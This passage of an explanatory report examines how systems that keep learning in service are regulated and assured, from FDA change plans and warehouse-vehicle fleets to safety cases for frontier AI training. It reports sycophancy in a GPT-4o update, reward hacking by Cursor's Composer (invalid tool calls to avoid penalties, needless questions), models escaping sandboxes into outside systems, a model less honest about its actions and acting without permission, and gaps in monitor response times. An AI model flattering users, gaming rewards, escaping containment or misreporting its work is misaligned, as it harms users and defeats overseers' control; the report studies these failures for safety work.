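| 500 | 450 | 90% | 87.8% | Fail |

If the retrained version passes and false alarms have fallen significantly, the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, documents the change and releases the new version. The manufacturer doesn't need to make a new submission.

In the FDA's second scenario, the manufacturer finds that the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. This may be an improvement, but the plan included no methods for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can claim that the software makes them.

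In another example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings makes a change that the plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer would again need to make a new submission, because the plan authorises the change only with the agreed test.

### Does the FDA allow continuous learning?

In principle, the FDA allows devices to keep learning in service. Updates under a plan could range from yearly or less often to continuous, as the device adapts to new data during use. Software may apply them automatically, and they may differ between hospitals or even patients. The FDA suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before submitting a plan.

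The FDA had authorised change plans but no adaptive AI device by November 2024, according to an official quoted by Healthcare Dive. That report is nearly two years old, but it suggests that a plan is much easier to authorise when people control the updates.

Much of the difficulty comes from the protocol, which would require a device that learns continuously to test each new version automatically before using it. The test would need correctly labelled episodes, and in intensive care a clinician may have to provide the labels by deciding whether a patient really was unstable.

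Local learning makes the shortage of data worse. With a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 2 points, software that detects exactly 90% of real episodes needs about 610 of them to pass the test. A hospital with 40 episodes a month would take about 15 months to collect them, and a version exactly as good as the original would still fail about half the time. The manufacturer could pool data from many hospitals, but this would show that the learning method works on average, not that one hospital's version is safe.

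The FDA (2026) is seeking comments on devices that use generative AI. These devices can change when somebody revises their prompts or safeguards, or replaces the foundation model, a general-purpose model on which the device may be built. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency's discussion paper also raises monitoring of the foundation model. The discussion paper is not guidance or policy, and comments are due by 19 October 2026.

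Relying on later monitoring is reasonable if errors are easy to notice and the manufacturer can quickly restore the old version. It's much harder to justify if an error's effects look like ordinary illness, because many patients could be harmed before anyone suspects the software.

### Continued learning under EU law

The AI Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning in service. Under Article 43, changes to such a system don't count as a substantial modification if the provider predetermined them at the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply with the Act. This resembles an FDA change plan, but the Act doesn't describe a protocol in as much detail.

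An outside body may never examine the change plan. For some high-risk uses, including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It could therefore write its own change plan, decide that the plan is adequate and start updating the system. For products such as medical devices, the assessment follows the law covering those products, which often requires an outside body.

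Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which the biased outputs of a system that keeps learning influence its future inputs. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible. In the intensive-care example, a correct alarm may lead a nurse to treat the patient before they seriously deteriorate. If the software records this as a false alarm, it may learn not to sound the alarm next time.

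The same article requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. This requirement should also cover dangers such as forgetting, though the article gives no test for them.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. So it will be some time before anyone knows how detailed an Article 43 plan has to be.

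The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is stricter about learning systems that perform safety functions. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, as well as machinery with such systems built in. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves. The manufacturer must also set limits on the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.

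Whether these provisions cover the warehouse vehicle's learner depends largely on which component keeps people safe. The learner may fall outside them if it only chooses routes and a fixed safety layer protects people, but it probably falls within them if it decides when to brake for people. A frozen braking model is harder to classify because the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving".

### Road vehicles and British workplaces

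ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives carmakers guidance on AI and safety. Carmakers who follow it make a safety argument for the AI system and continue safety measures once vehicles are in use, such as monitoring them in the field. This approach suits periodic retraining, in which engineers find a problem in field data, then develop and assess a new version. The guidance does not by itself authorise a car to change its own braking behaviour on the road.

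In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) mostly enforces law that sets goals without prescribing how to achieve them. According to HSE, this law applies to all technologies. If AI affects health and safety at work, somebody must assess the risks and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also checks the safety of machinery supplied for workplaces. It describes no special rule for systems that learn in service.

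An employer must review a risk assessment if there is reason to think it is no longer valid. This rule can cover a learning vehicle, but the employer has to judge when the vehicle has changed enough to need a review. An employer running a small warehouse may not be able to tell unless the supplier reports what the vehicle has learned.

HSE's research may not yet show how common it is for AI systems to keep learning in service. HSE surveyed industrial uses of AI, but none of its seven questions was about whether the system changes after installation (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*).

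### Dynamic safety cases

An ordinary safety case describes the evidence available at approval, while in a dynamic safety case engineers use operating data to update the argument while the system is in use. For each claim that could become false, they choose a measurement, set a threshold and decide in advance what to do if the data cross it. They then collect the data. If the threshold is crossed, they might lower the vehicle's speed limit, restore an earlier version of the system or stop using the vehicle.

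For example, the warehouse vehicle's safety case might include the claim that its detector misses no more than one person in 10,000. A detector with exactly that miss rate would average two misses in 20,000 encounters and would have five or more only about 5% of the time. Engineers might therefore decide that five misses in 20,000 encounters invalidate the claim.

That threshold avoids most false alarms, but it isn't very sensitive. If the miss rate doubled, there would be only a 37% chance of seeing five or more misses in 20,000 encounters. A threshold of three would detect the doubling 76% of the time, but would also reject a detector that was exactly at the limit 32% of the time. Somebody has to choose between more unnecessary shutdowns and more undetected failures, because statistics can only describe the trade-off.

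It can be even harder to decide which claim an event contradicts. Suppose the vehicle stops 10 centimetres from a worker. The brakes may have been weaker than the safety case assumes, which calls for a lower speed. The detector may have reacted late, which calls for a different model. Or the worker may have run out from behind a shelf. That may show that the safety case was wrong about how people behave, but a company could also blame the worker and leave the safety case unchanged.

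Software can update only the claims in a safety case that it has measurements for, so engineers need to name someone to watch for changes that affect the others. For example, a safety case may assume that only trained adults enter the warehouse. If the owner starts giving school tours, that assumption becomes false, but engineers can't learn this from a perfect braking record.

A change plan is a good place to settle these questions before anyone has a stake in the answers. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider how they will track adverse events for different updates and respond to unexpected hazards, and whether they have criteria for restoring a previous version. An independent reviewer should approve the thresholds and any later change to them.

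### For and against freezing

Freezing a model lets evidence about it accumulate, because every test and every week of service involves the same version. After an accident, an investigator can load that version and try to reproduce the failure. A frozen model also can't learn errors from a faulty sensor's data.

But a frozen model can still become less safe as conditions around it change, so it needs monitoring too. Hospitals change their equipment and treatments, and warehouses replace their floors. The FDA wants manufacturers to explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data so that performance reflects current patients and standards of care.

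Delay can also cause harm. Suppose the intensive-care software faces 10,000 real episodes a month across all hospitals and misses 10% of them, while a retrained version would miss only 8%. Waiting nine months for approval would mean 1,800 extra missed episodes. But if the new version missed 12% and nobody noticed for nine months, releasing it immediately would cause just as many extra misses. Faster release therefore helps only if testing can distinguish a version that misses 8% from one that misses 12%.

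The dispute therefore depends largely on how fast conditions change compared with how long it takes to retrain and test. NCC Group considers continuous learning particularly useful when the data change slowly, but slow change also leaves time to release successive frozen versions under a change plan. Frozen versions seem the better choice for most safety functions. The case for online learning is strongest when there is no time to retrain and test, as on an aircraft that has just lost part of its tail, but the pilot would then be relying on untested behaviour.

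## What does large-scale deployment add to the problem?

An update made under a change plan matters more when thousands of units receive it. A large fleet collects evidence about a shared version far faster than a single unit can, but any mistake in that version is repeated in every unit at once. The fleet's behaviour can also distort the data it learns from next.

### One shared learner or 10,000 separate ones

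Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 warehouse vehicles in service, and each faces three safety demands a day, such as a person stepping out in front of it. Each vehicle could learn only from its own experience, or all of them could send their data to a central learner, which trains one new version and sends it to the whole fleet.

If a version handles about 30,000 demands without a failure, one can claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000. The table shows how long it takes to collect 30,000 demands if nothing changes in the meantime.

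| Arrangement | Demands per version per day | Time to reach 30,000 | Limit on failure probability after one day without failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version on all 10,000 vehicles | 30,000 | 1 day | 0.01% |
| Trial version on 1% of vehicles | 300 | 100 days | 1% |
| A different version on every vehicle | 3 | 27 years | 63% |

As with pooled hospital data, the combined records of vehicles that learn separately show only how the average vehicle performs. Suppose ten vehicles in a fleet of 10,000 have each learned something that makes them fail on one demand in ten, and the rest never fail. The average failure rate is then 1 in 10,000 demands, but people near those ten vehicles face a thousand times that risk. Vehicles given the same experience could still differ, because what an ART network learns also depends on the order of its inputs.

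Separate learning does keep mistakes local. If one vehicle learns to brake too late, only its own three demands a day are at risk. If a shared update makes every vehicle fail on 1% of demands, the fleet has about 300 failures on the first day. The manufacturer could combine the two designs by giving every vehicle the same tested braking function and letting each learn only its own routes.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one shared policy on 16 two-armed robots that restocked shelves, made tea and packed shoes. A central learner pooled the robots' experience and sent them an updated policy every 50 training steps. After about 60 robot-hours of live data, the average task score was 95%.

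*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends the approach to 96 robots. On a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, and the best result on any of the five tasks was 99.2%. Each figure comes from 120 trials on robots that had not supplied training data. Even the best result supports only a claim that the failure rate is below about 4%, and these figures measure task completion, not safety. Although the robots share a learner, they could run different versions while learning continued, so the fleet may not have a single configuration baseline. Engineers need to record which version produced each action, as this system does.

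### Rare failures become daily events

If the shared version fails on exactly 1 demand in 10,000, the owner of one vehicle sees a failure about once in nine years, while the manufacturer sees three a day across the fleet. A failure rate that seems acceptable for one vehicle may therefore be too high for the fleet.

Showing that a fleet's total number of failures is low takes as long for a large fleet as for a small one. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet averages fewer than one failure a year takes about three failure-free years, whether it has 100 vehicles or 10,000. The larger fleet collects more evidence each day, but it needs a proportionately lower failure rate per vehicle to stay under the same total.

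A large fleet does help engineers discover unusual situations. An event that one vehicle encounters once in 27 years happens somewhere in this fleet about once a day. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that systems in open environments need an "outer loop", in which engineers detect new situations, collect data on them and retrain the system. It also notes that estimates of how well a system detects novelty assume that known novelties resemble future ones, which nobody can check before deployment.

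Fleet averages can hide a dangerous site just as they can hide a dangerous vehicle. Suppose 100 vehicles work on wet floors and fail on 1% of demands, while the others never fail. The fleet average is again 1 in 10,000. Engineers therefore need to analyse the record by site and conditions as well as in total.

A good record at one site, such as a dry warehouse, is also limited evidence about another, such as a wet one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much an assessor can rely on evidence from one operating context in another. In its example, 200 failure-free scenarios in the new context support at least 84.4% confidence. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old context raises this to about 89.9%. Adding more old-context scenarios beyond that brings little further gain.

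### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose the vehicles save a camera image only when their detector finds a person, and engineers train the next version on the saved images. Of 1,000 people the vehicles meet, 100 are crouching, and the detector misses half of those. The saved images show 950 people, about 5% of them crouching. If the next version has too few examples and misses three-quarters of crouching people, their share of the next dataset falls below 3%. Each version's accuracy on its own saved images is still 100%, because the vehicles save only images of people it detected.

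Engineers can weaken this loop by saving a random sample of images regardless of the detector's output and asking people to label them. They would need a large sample if crouching people are rare.

A loop can also form when the definition of success ignores safety. The robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* learn by imitating their own successful attempts, and operators label each attempt only as a success or a failure. If warehouse vehicles learned this way, a journey that passed 10 centimetres from a worker would count as a success as long as the vehicle delivered its pallet, and the whole fleet might copy the near miss. Operators would need a separate label for successful but unsafe journeys.

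People adapt as well. If the vehicles always brake early, workers may stop looking before they step out. The vehicles then have to brake for people more often, and an update that brakes slightly later could be more dangerous than it would have been before workers formed the habit. If every site runs the same version, the habit may form at all of them, leaving engineers with no unaffected site for comparison. Keeping some sites on an older approved version would help, provided that version is still safe there.

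### Staged release

With staged release, a manufacturer gives an update to a few units first and expands only if the results are good. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty about a self-driving car's safety, but developers need some confidence in its safety before they allow such use. The paper proposes combining validation, sound engineering, feedback after deployment and a good safety culture.

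In the warehouse example, a one-day trial on 1% of the fleet covers 300 demands. The trial will probably detect an update that fails on 5% of demands. An update that fails on 0.1%, ten times the intended limit, has a 74% chance of completing the trial without a failure, and would then cause about 30 failures on its first day across the whole fleet.

The speed of expansion also matters. After 300 failure-free demands, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, so expanding to 10% of the fleet could cause about 30 failures the next day. Doubling the trial each day would limit the expected number at that rate to about six on the second day, but would take a week to reach the whole fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports that Bishop and colleagues formalised a similar approach for autonomous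 vehicles, called "confidence bootstrapping". Safe operation at each stage supports a cautious prediction about a limited period ahead, which determines how far deployment can expand.

These calculations assume that the trial vehicles face typical demands. Testing a hundred vehicles in one dry warehouse gives little evidence about how they perform on wet floors. A short trial also misses slow effects, such as changes in workers' habits. It also misses problems that appear only when most vehicles have the update, such as all of them choosing the same aisle.

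### Shadow running

In shadow running, a new version receives live inputs and calculates what it would do, while the approved version stays in control. The whole fleet can do this at once, so engineers can compare the two versions on 30,000 demands a day and find crashes, slow calculations and cases where they disagree.

Testing a new version on recorded journeys gives useful evidence about a detector, because whether a person was in the aisle doesn't depend on which version was running. It gives weaker evidence about a policy. Suppose the approved version slowed before a corner where the new one would have kept its speed. After that, the recording shows only what happened to the slower vehicle, so it can't test how the new version would respond to a person it met at full speed.

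Engineers then have to reconstruct what would have happened. Salako and Muhammad discuss the same difficulty for a safety monitor that intervenes. If a vehicle brakes and no accident follows, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Simulation can estimate what would have happened without braking, but the estimate depends on the model and may not be definitive.

Their main result is that assessors can dangerously overestimate software's reliability, even when using failure records cautiously, if the records don't show whether each failure was a false alarm or a missed danger. A fleet's log should therefore include the type of failure as well as the software version, inputs and operating conditions.

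### Rollback and limits on the update rate

Rollback limits harm by replacing a faulty update with an earlier version. It doesn't detect faults, so how much harm it prevents depends on how soon somebody notices the fault. If the update that fails on 1% of demands stays in service for four days, it causes about 1,200 failures.

Restoring the earlier software may not be enough, because workers' habits or the floor may have changed since engineers tested that version. Google could fall back on conventional rules in its cooling systems because those rules still worked. Vehicles that learn separately have no common version to return to, so each needs its own saved and tested version. A vehicle that has lost its network connection may also keep running the faulty update.

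If a shared learner keeps training on data from a faulty version, the fault may return in the next update. Engineers should be able to remove those data and restore the learner itself to an earlier state.

Limiting the update rate gives each version time to build up evidence. Thomas (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, notes that testing has to start again after a change unless a formal argument shows that the change can't affect reliability. With an update every five hours, each version in this fleet would face about 6,250 demands. If none failed, that would support a failure rate below about 1 in 2,100. With weekly updates, each version would face 30,000 demands in its first day, and the fleet could keep using it for another six days with that evidence in hand.

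A rate limit can't reveal a fault by itself, and it can delay an urgent repair. The manufacturer should exempt rollbacks to an approved version from the limit, though a new repair still needs testing.

### GPT-4o and the approval of users

Several of these checks can miss the same problem, as happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. As well as flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health.

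OpenAI uses RL to make highly rated responses more likely, combining several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update to GPT‑4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including newer data and changes to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes more of the problem to short-term feedback.

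OpenAI's tests before release generally gave good results, but none specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their responses with those of other users. The group seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it despite the testers' concerns.

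The A/B test was a poor check on this update because OpenAI's usual measures for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just started to reward the same kind of approval. A model that has learned to please people should do well on those ratings, so a larger trial using them might only have made OpenAI more confident.

OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk, but OpenAI had no release test for it. In terms of the 4+1 principles, OpenAI had a safety requirement but had not adequately verified that the model met it.

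The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and allow behavioural problems to block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, sometimes add a trial phase for volunteers, and explain the known limitations of smaller updates. These changes address the faults it identified, but its account contains no evidence of how well they work.

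### Cursor's updates every few hours

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has updated its models from live use much more often. Its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handled over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). In a simplified version of the model's reward function, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for no suggestion. Showing a suggestion with probability *p* of acceptance therefore gives an average reward of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model maximizes its average reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

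The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, users would accept about as many suggestions as before and reject fewer. This benefits programmers, but it is almost exactly what the reward measured.

The learning method needs data from the version it is currently improving, so Cursor has to release each version before it can calculate the next update. A full cycle of this deliberate feedback loop took 1.5 to 2 hours, and a long safety test between versions would slow the learning.

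*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks. Each cycle turns billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from user interactions into reward signals, updates the model and tests it for serious loss of performance. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or confidence intervals for these figures.

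They also report two cases of reward hacking. Composer uses software tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool request, so these failures disappeared from the data, like the missed people in the vehicles' saved images. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided any penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

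In the second case, Composer learned to ask for clarification when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions were useful, but the reward never discouraged excessive questioning, and the share of responses with edits started to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder in live use, because real users notice when a model fails to help them. That is plausible when the user is a programmer who wants working code. But early GPT-4o users liked a model that flattered them, so user satisfaction can't be the only check.

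Neither Cursor nor OpenAI was running a safety-rated system. Their accounts don't include a permitted rate of dangerous failures or a count of safety demands, so even 400 million requests a day don't support a claim about functional safety. The comparison does support measuring something that training doesn't reward. Cursor found its second reward hack by monitoring how often Composer edited code, whereas OpenAI's A/B test relied partly on the kind of approval that OpenAI had started to reward. It was also acceptable for Cursor to find the problem after release, because a programmer can ignore a needless question. A vehicle manufacturer would need to find a similar fault before the update controlled any brakes.

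## Do safety cases work for reinforcement learning of general-purpose AI models?

Writing a safety case can make a developer decide in advance what would stop a training run, but the case can't yet show with much confidence that reinforcement learning (RL) of a general-purpose model is acceptably safe. OpenAI has begun to write such cases and describes a rigorous one as something to work towards. Critics doubt that anyone can list the hazards, that evidence about a model stays valid as training changes it, and that the company training the model can judge the case fairly.

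### Training as an operation

Training a general-purpose model can do real damage, whereas the warehouse vehicle can't injure anyone while it learns in a simulator. The developer gives the model a task, such as repairing a program, and lets it run code and use other software tools. A grader scores the result, and that score is the reward. If any tool connects to outside systems, the model can affect them during training, before any release test.

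In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left an environment meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives the date as 2 September, but an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October fits the 20th. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

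Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments in 2026. It separately delayed pretraining, the stage in which new models learn to predict text, by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic said it decided on the delay independently of any safety incidents.

OpenAI restarted training without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's own test agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave them some access. In October METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI plans to restore access once better safeguards justify it, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access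 for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't said what those safeguards would be. The FDA expects a change plan to set its acceptance criteria in advance, and a safety case for training needs to do so too.

### OpenAI's proposal

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, meaning one that trains one of the most capable models in existence. The guidelines cover only RL training, not later use of the model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

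The argument is that training should make harmful behaviour unlikely, containment should keep the model away from outside systems if it misbehaves anyway, and monitoring should let people stop it in time.

For the part about training, developers and AI agents review the tasks for loopholes that allow reward hacking, and developers adjust the graders to penalise it. Developers also test whether the model behaves as intended, track how often it recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders must not have access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. If graders penalised bad intentions in that reasoning, the model might learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them.

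Containment depends on sandboxes, the isolated computing environments in which the model works, and on the security of the research systems around them. OpenAI wants developers to attack these defences with checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) and close any gaps they find. Developers also have to store records of the agents' activity where nobody, including the agents, can alter them.

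The monitoring system needs high recall, meaning it catches nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds, but high recall usually brings false alarms. Suppose one training episode in a million contains a serious violation, and a monitor catches 99% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless episodes. It raises about 1,000 false alarms for each violation it catches. If a second check wrongly confirms only 1% of those false alarms, about ten remain, but that check may also dismiss a real violation. OpenAI's system works in stages like this, with detectors that use little computing passing suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more. In August the company estimated that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

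The rules for continuing a run require more than an ordinary internal review. According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent with a separate risk estimate. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If a new discovery, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company has to start a plan to pause every affected run.

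How much protection monitoring gives depends partly on how long it takes to stop the model. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. By November the company could stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. If the August timings still apply, nearly all the delay comes before the order. An agent that acts every five seconds could take about 720 actions in that hour. A safety case for training therefore has to show that an hour of misbehaviour is tolerable.

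### What safety engineers would add

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a University of York approach to both narrow and general-purpose AI. The argument is balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). It is balanced because it addresses safety alongside concerns such as privacy and fairness, integrated because it connects the technical evidence to its social and ethical context, and grounded because it follows established practice in matching effort to risk. It starts with the whole system in its setting, as AMLAS-RL does when it derives a policy's requirements from the system's hazards.

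For a training run, that setting includes other companies' computers and the people who rely on them. Those companies haven't agreed to take part in the training and can't weigh its risks. OpenAI's guidelines require prompt notice to outsiders affected by an incident, but a BIG argument would have to cover the risks to them before the run starts.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the safety cases that AI researchers had proposed by then. Their main complaint is that these cases rely mostly on whether tests found anything wrong with a finished model. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe through decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only one step. An AI developer should likewise be able to explain how its choice of training data or methods reduced each hazard. Otherwise, they warn, the case may become "paper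 safety", a document that confirms a decision the company has already made.

That criticism is partly unfair to the earlier work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training as development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it discusses the rest of a system's life, but only briefly.

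OpenAI's later proposal meets part of the criticism by requiring a safety case during training. But it doesn't cover deployment, and Feakins and colleagues also object to using separate cases for different stages of a model's lifecycle. The effects of a training choice may appear only later. For example, a model that learns to act without asking permission during training may do little harm in a sandbox, but much more once a customer gives it access to company accounts.

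Feakins and colleagues illustrate their alternative with an argument about two hazards: a model that hides its aims from its developers, and one that can help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, deployment and later use. The evidence comes from published research on various methods and models, so the example shows how to structure an argument but doesn't establish that any particular model is safe. They also doubt that mathematical proof can work for general-purpose networks, and acknowledge that the field lacks the industry standards that engineers in other fields use to derive detailed requirements.

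### Can anyone list the hazards?

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls OpenAI's proposal a good list to aspire to but worries that it relies on enumerating risks. Even if a company did everything on the list, he wouldn't count the result as a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI concedes some of this when it says that matching aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

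Safety engineers don't expect the first list of hazards to be complete. Feakins and colleagues recommend a hazard log that engineers add to throughout the system's life. This works well if a new hazard first appears in a mild form, but it can't help if the first failure is catastrophic. David Robinson, a safety lead who left OpenAI in October, argued that relying on trial and error guarantees periodic failures, which the industry may no longer be able to withstand. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he wants AI companies to use layers of safeguards, as nuclear plants and airports do, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

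Extreme harms are also hard to fit into the usual calculation of risk. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear infinite. They suggest applying the British principle of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop adding precautions when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It isn't clear that this helps, because if the harm really is infinite, no precaution is disproportionate, including cancelling the training run. Somebody still has to put a finite value on the harm or set a limit on its probability.

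A developer can avoid much of this difficulty during training by limiting what the model can reach. Nobody needs a full list of a vehicle's possible mistakes if it is learning in a locked, empty building. Similarly, a model with no route to outside systems can't break into them, whatever it has learned. This isolation is probably the strongest part of OpenAI's case. It is much like the fixed safety layer around the warehouse vehicle. Unlike that layer, which doesn't weaken as the vehicle learns, a sandbox may become easier to escape as the model gets better at finding software flaws.

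Containment also ends when people start using the model for practical work. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on the model's alignment as the model gains access. A list of hazards therefore matters more in deployment, where the September guidelines don't apply.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed limiting capability itself. According to InfoCom, they argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. Under their plan, companies would have to prove their safeguards adequate each time a model was about to pass a set limit. This would leave a safety case with fewer hazards to cover, but only if the chosen measure of capability closely tracks the dangerous abilities.

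### Does the evidence hold for the next checkpoint?

As with other systems that keep learning, test results for one checkpoint don't automatically apply to the next, which may be less well aligned. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra, released less than a month before. The newer model was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission.

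OpenAI can reply that its tests found the problem and stopped the release. That is good evidence that testing each finished version works, but weaker evidence that training is safe, because a model that becomes less honest during a run may use tools before anyone tests it. A safety case for the run therefore needs tests at several checkpoints and a limit on the amount of training between them.

In August OpenAI used smaller runs to gather evidence before starting its largest run. Like simulator results, this evidence is useful only if the larger run produces similar behaviour, but the safety case also has to address new abilities that appear only at the larger scale. Tests are also less informative if the model recognises them, because it may behave differently when it detects no test.

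Evidence about containment seems more likely to carry over, since the barriers can stay the same while the model changes. But how well they work depends on the model they contain. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape. During a frontier run, however, the model in training may become stronger than any model that tested the barriers. Testing with each new checkpoint narrows this gap, but the next checkpoint may still find a flaw that the last one missed.

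A safety case for RL also can't rely on the sandbox's average failure rate. According to Asianet Newsable, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 attempted to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. Ordinary training may provoke far fewer attempts, but at that rate a million episodes would include 15,000. To keep the expected number of escapes below one, the sandbox would have to fail on fewer than 1 in 15,000 attempts. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 45,000 attempts without an escape, if the attempts were independent. They aren't, because one flaw can let every later attempt succeed. If escaping also leads to a higher score, RL will make the model more likely to try it again. The company would therefore have to detect the first escape and stop the run.

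### Can a developer judge its own case?

Developers in other industries, such as nuclear operators, also write their own safety cases, since they know most about the system. But a nuclear regulator can refuse to let an operator proceed, while in OpenAI's guidelines everyone with a veto works for the company. OpenAI also makes senior leaders answerable for the safety cases of their runs and considers safety in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to stop a dangerous run, but they may also have commercial reasons to continue. Thezvi would extend the veto to the board and to technical staff, so that it isn't concentrated at one level of management.

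OpenAI's best answer is that it paused training twice in 2026 and withheld a finished model. It says the pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage. In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) gives weight to this kind of evidence by asking for a stop that somebody has used or tested. But McKee also asks who outside the organisation checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree.

Outsiders now check some of OpenAI's work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the agreements the company signed with four assessors on 16 November.

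| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
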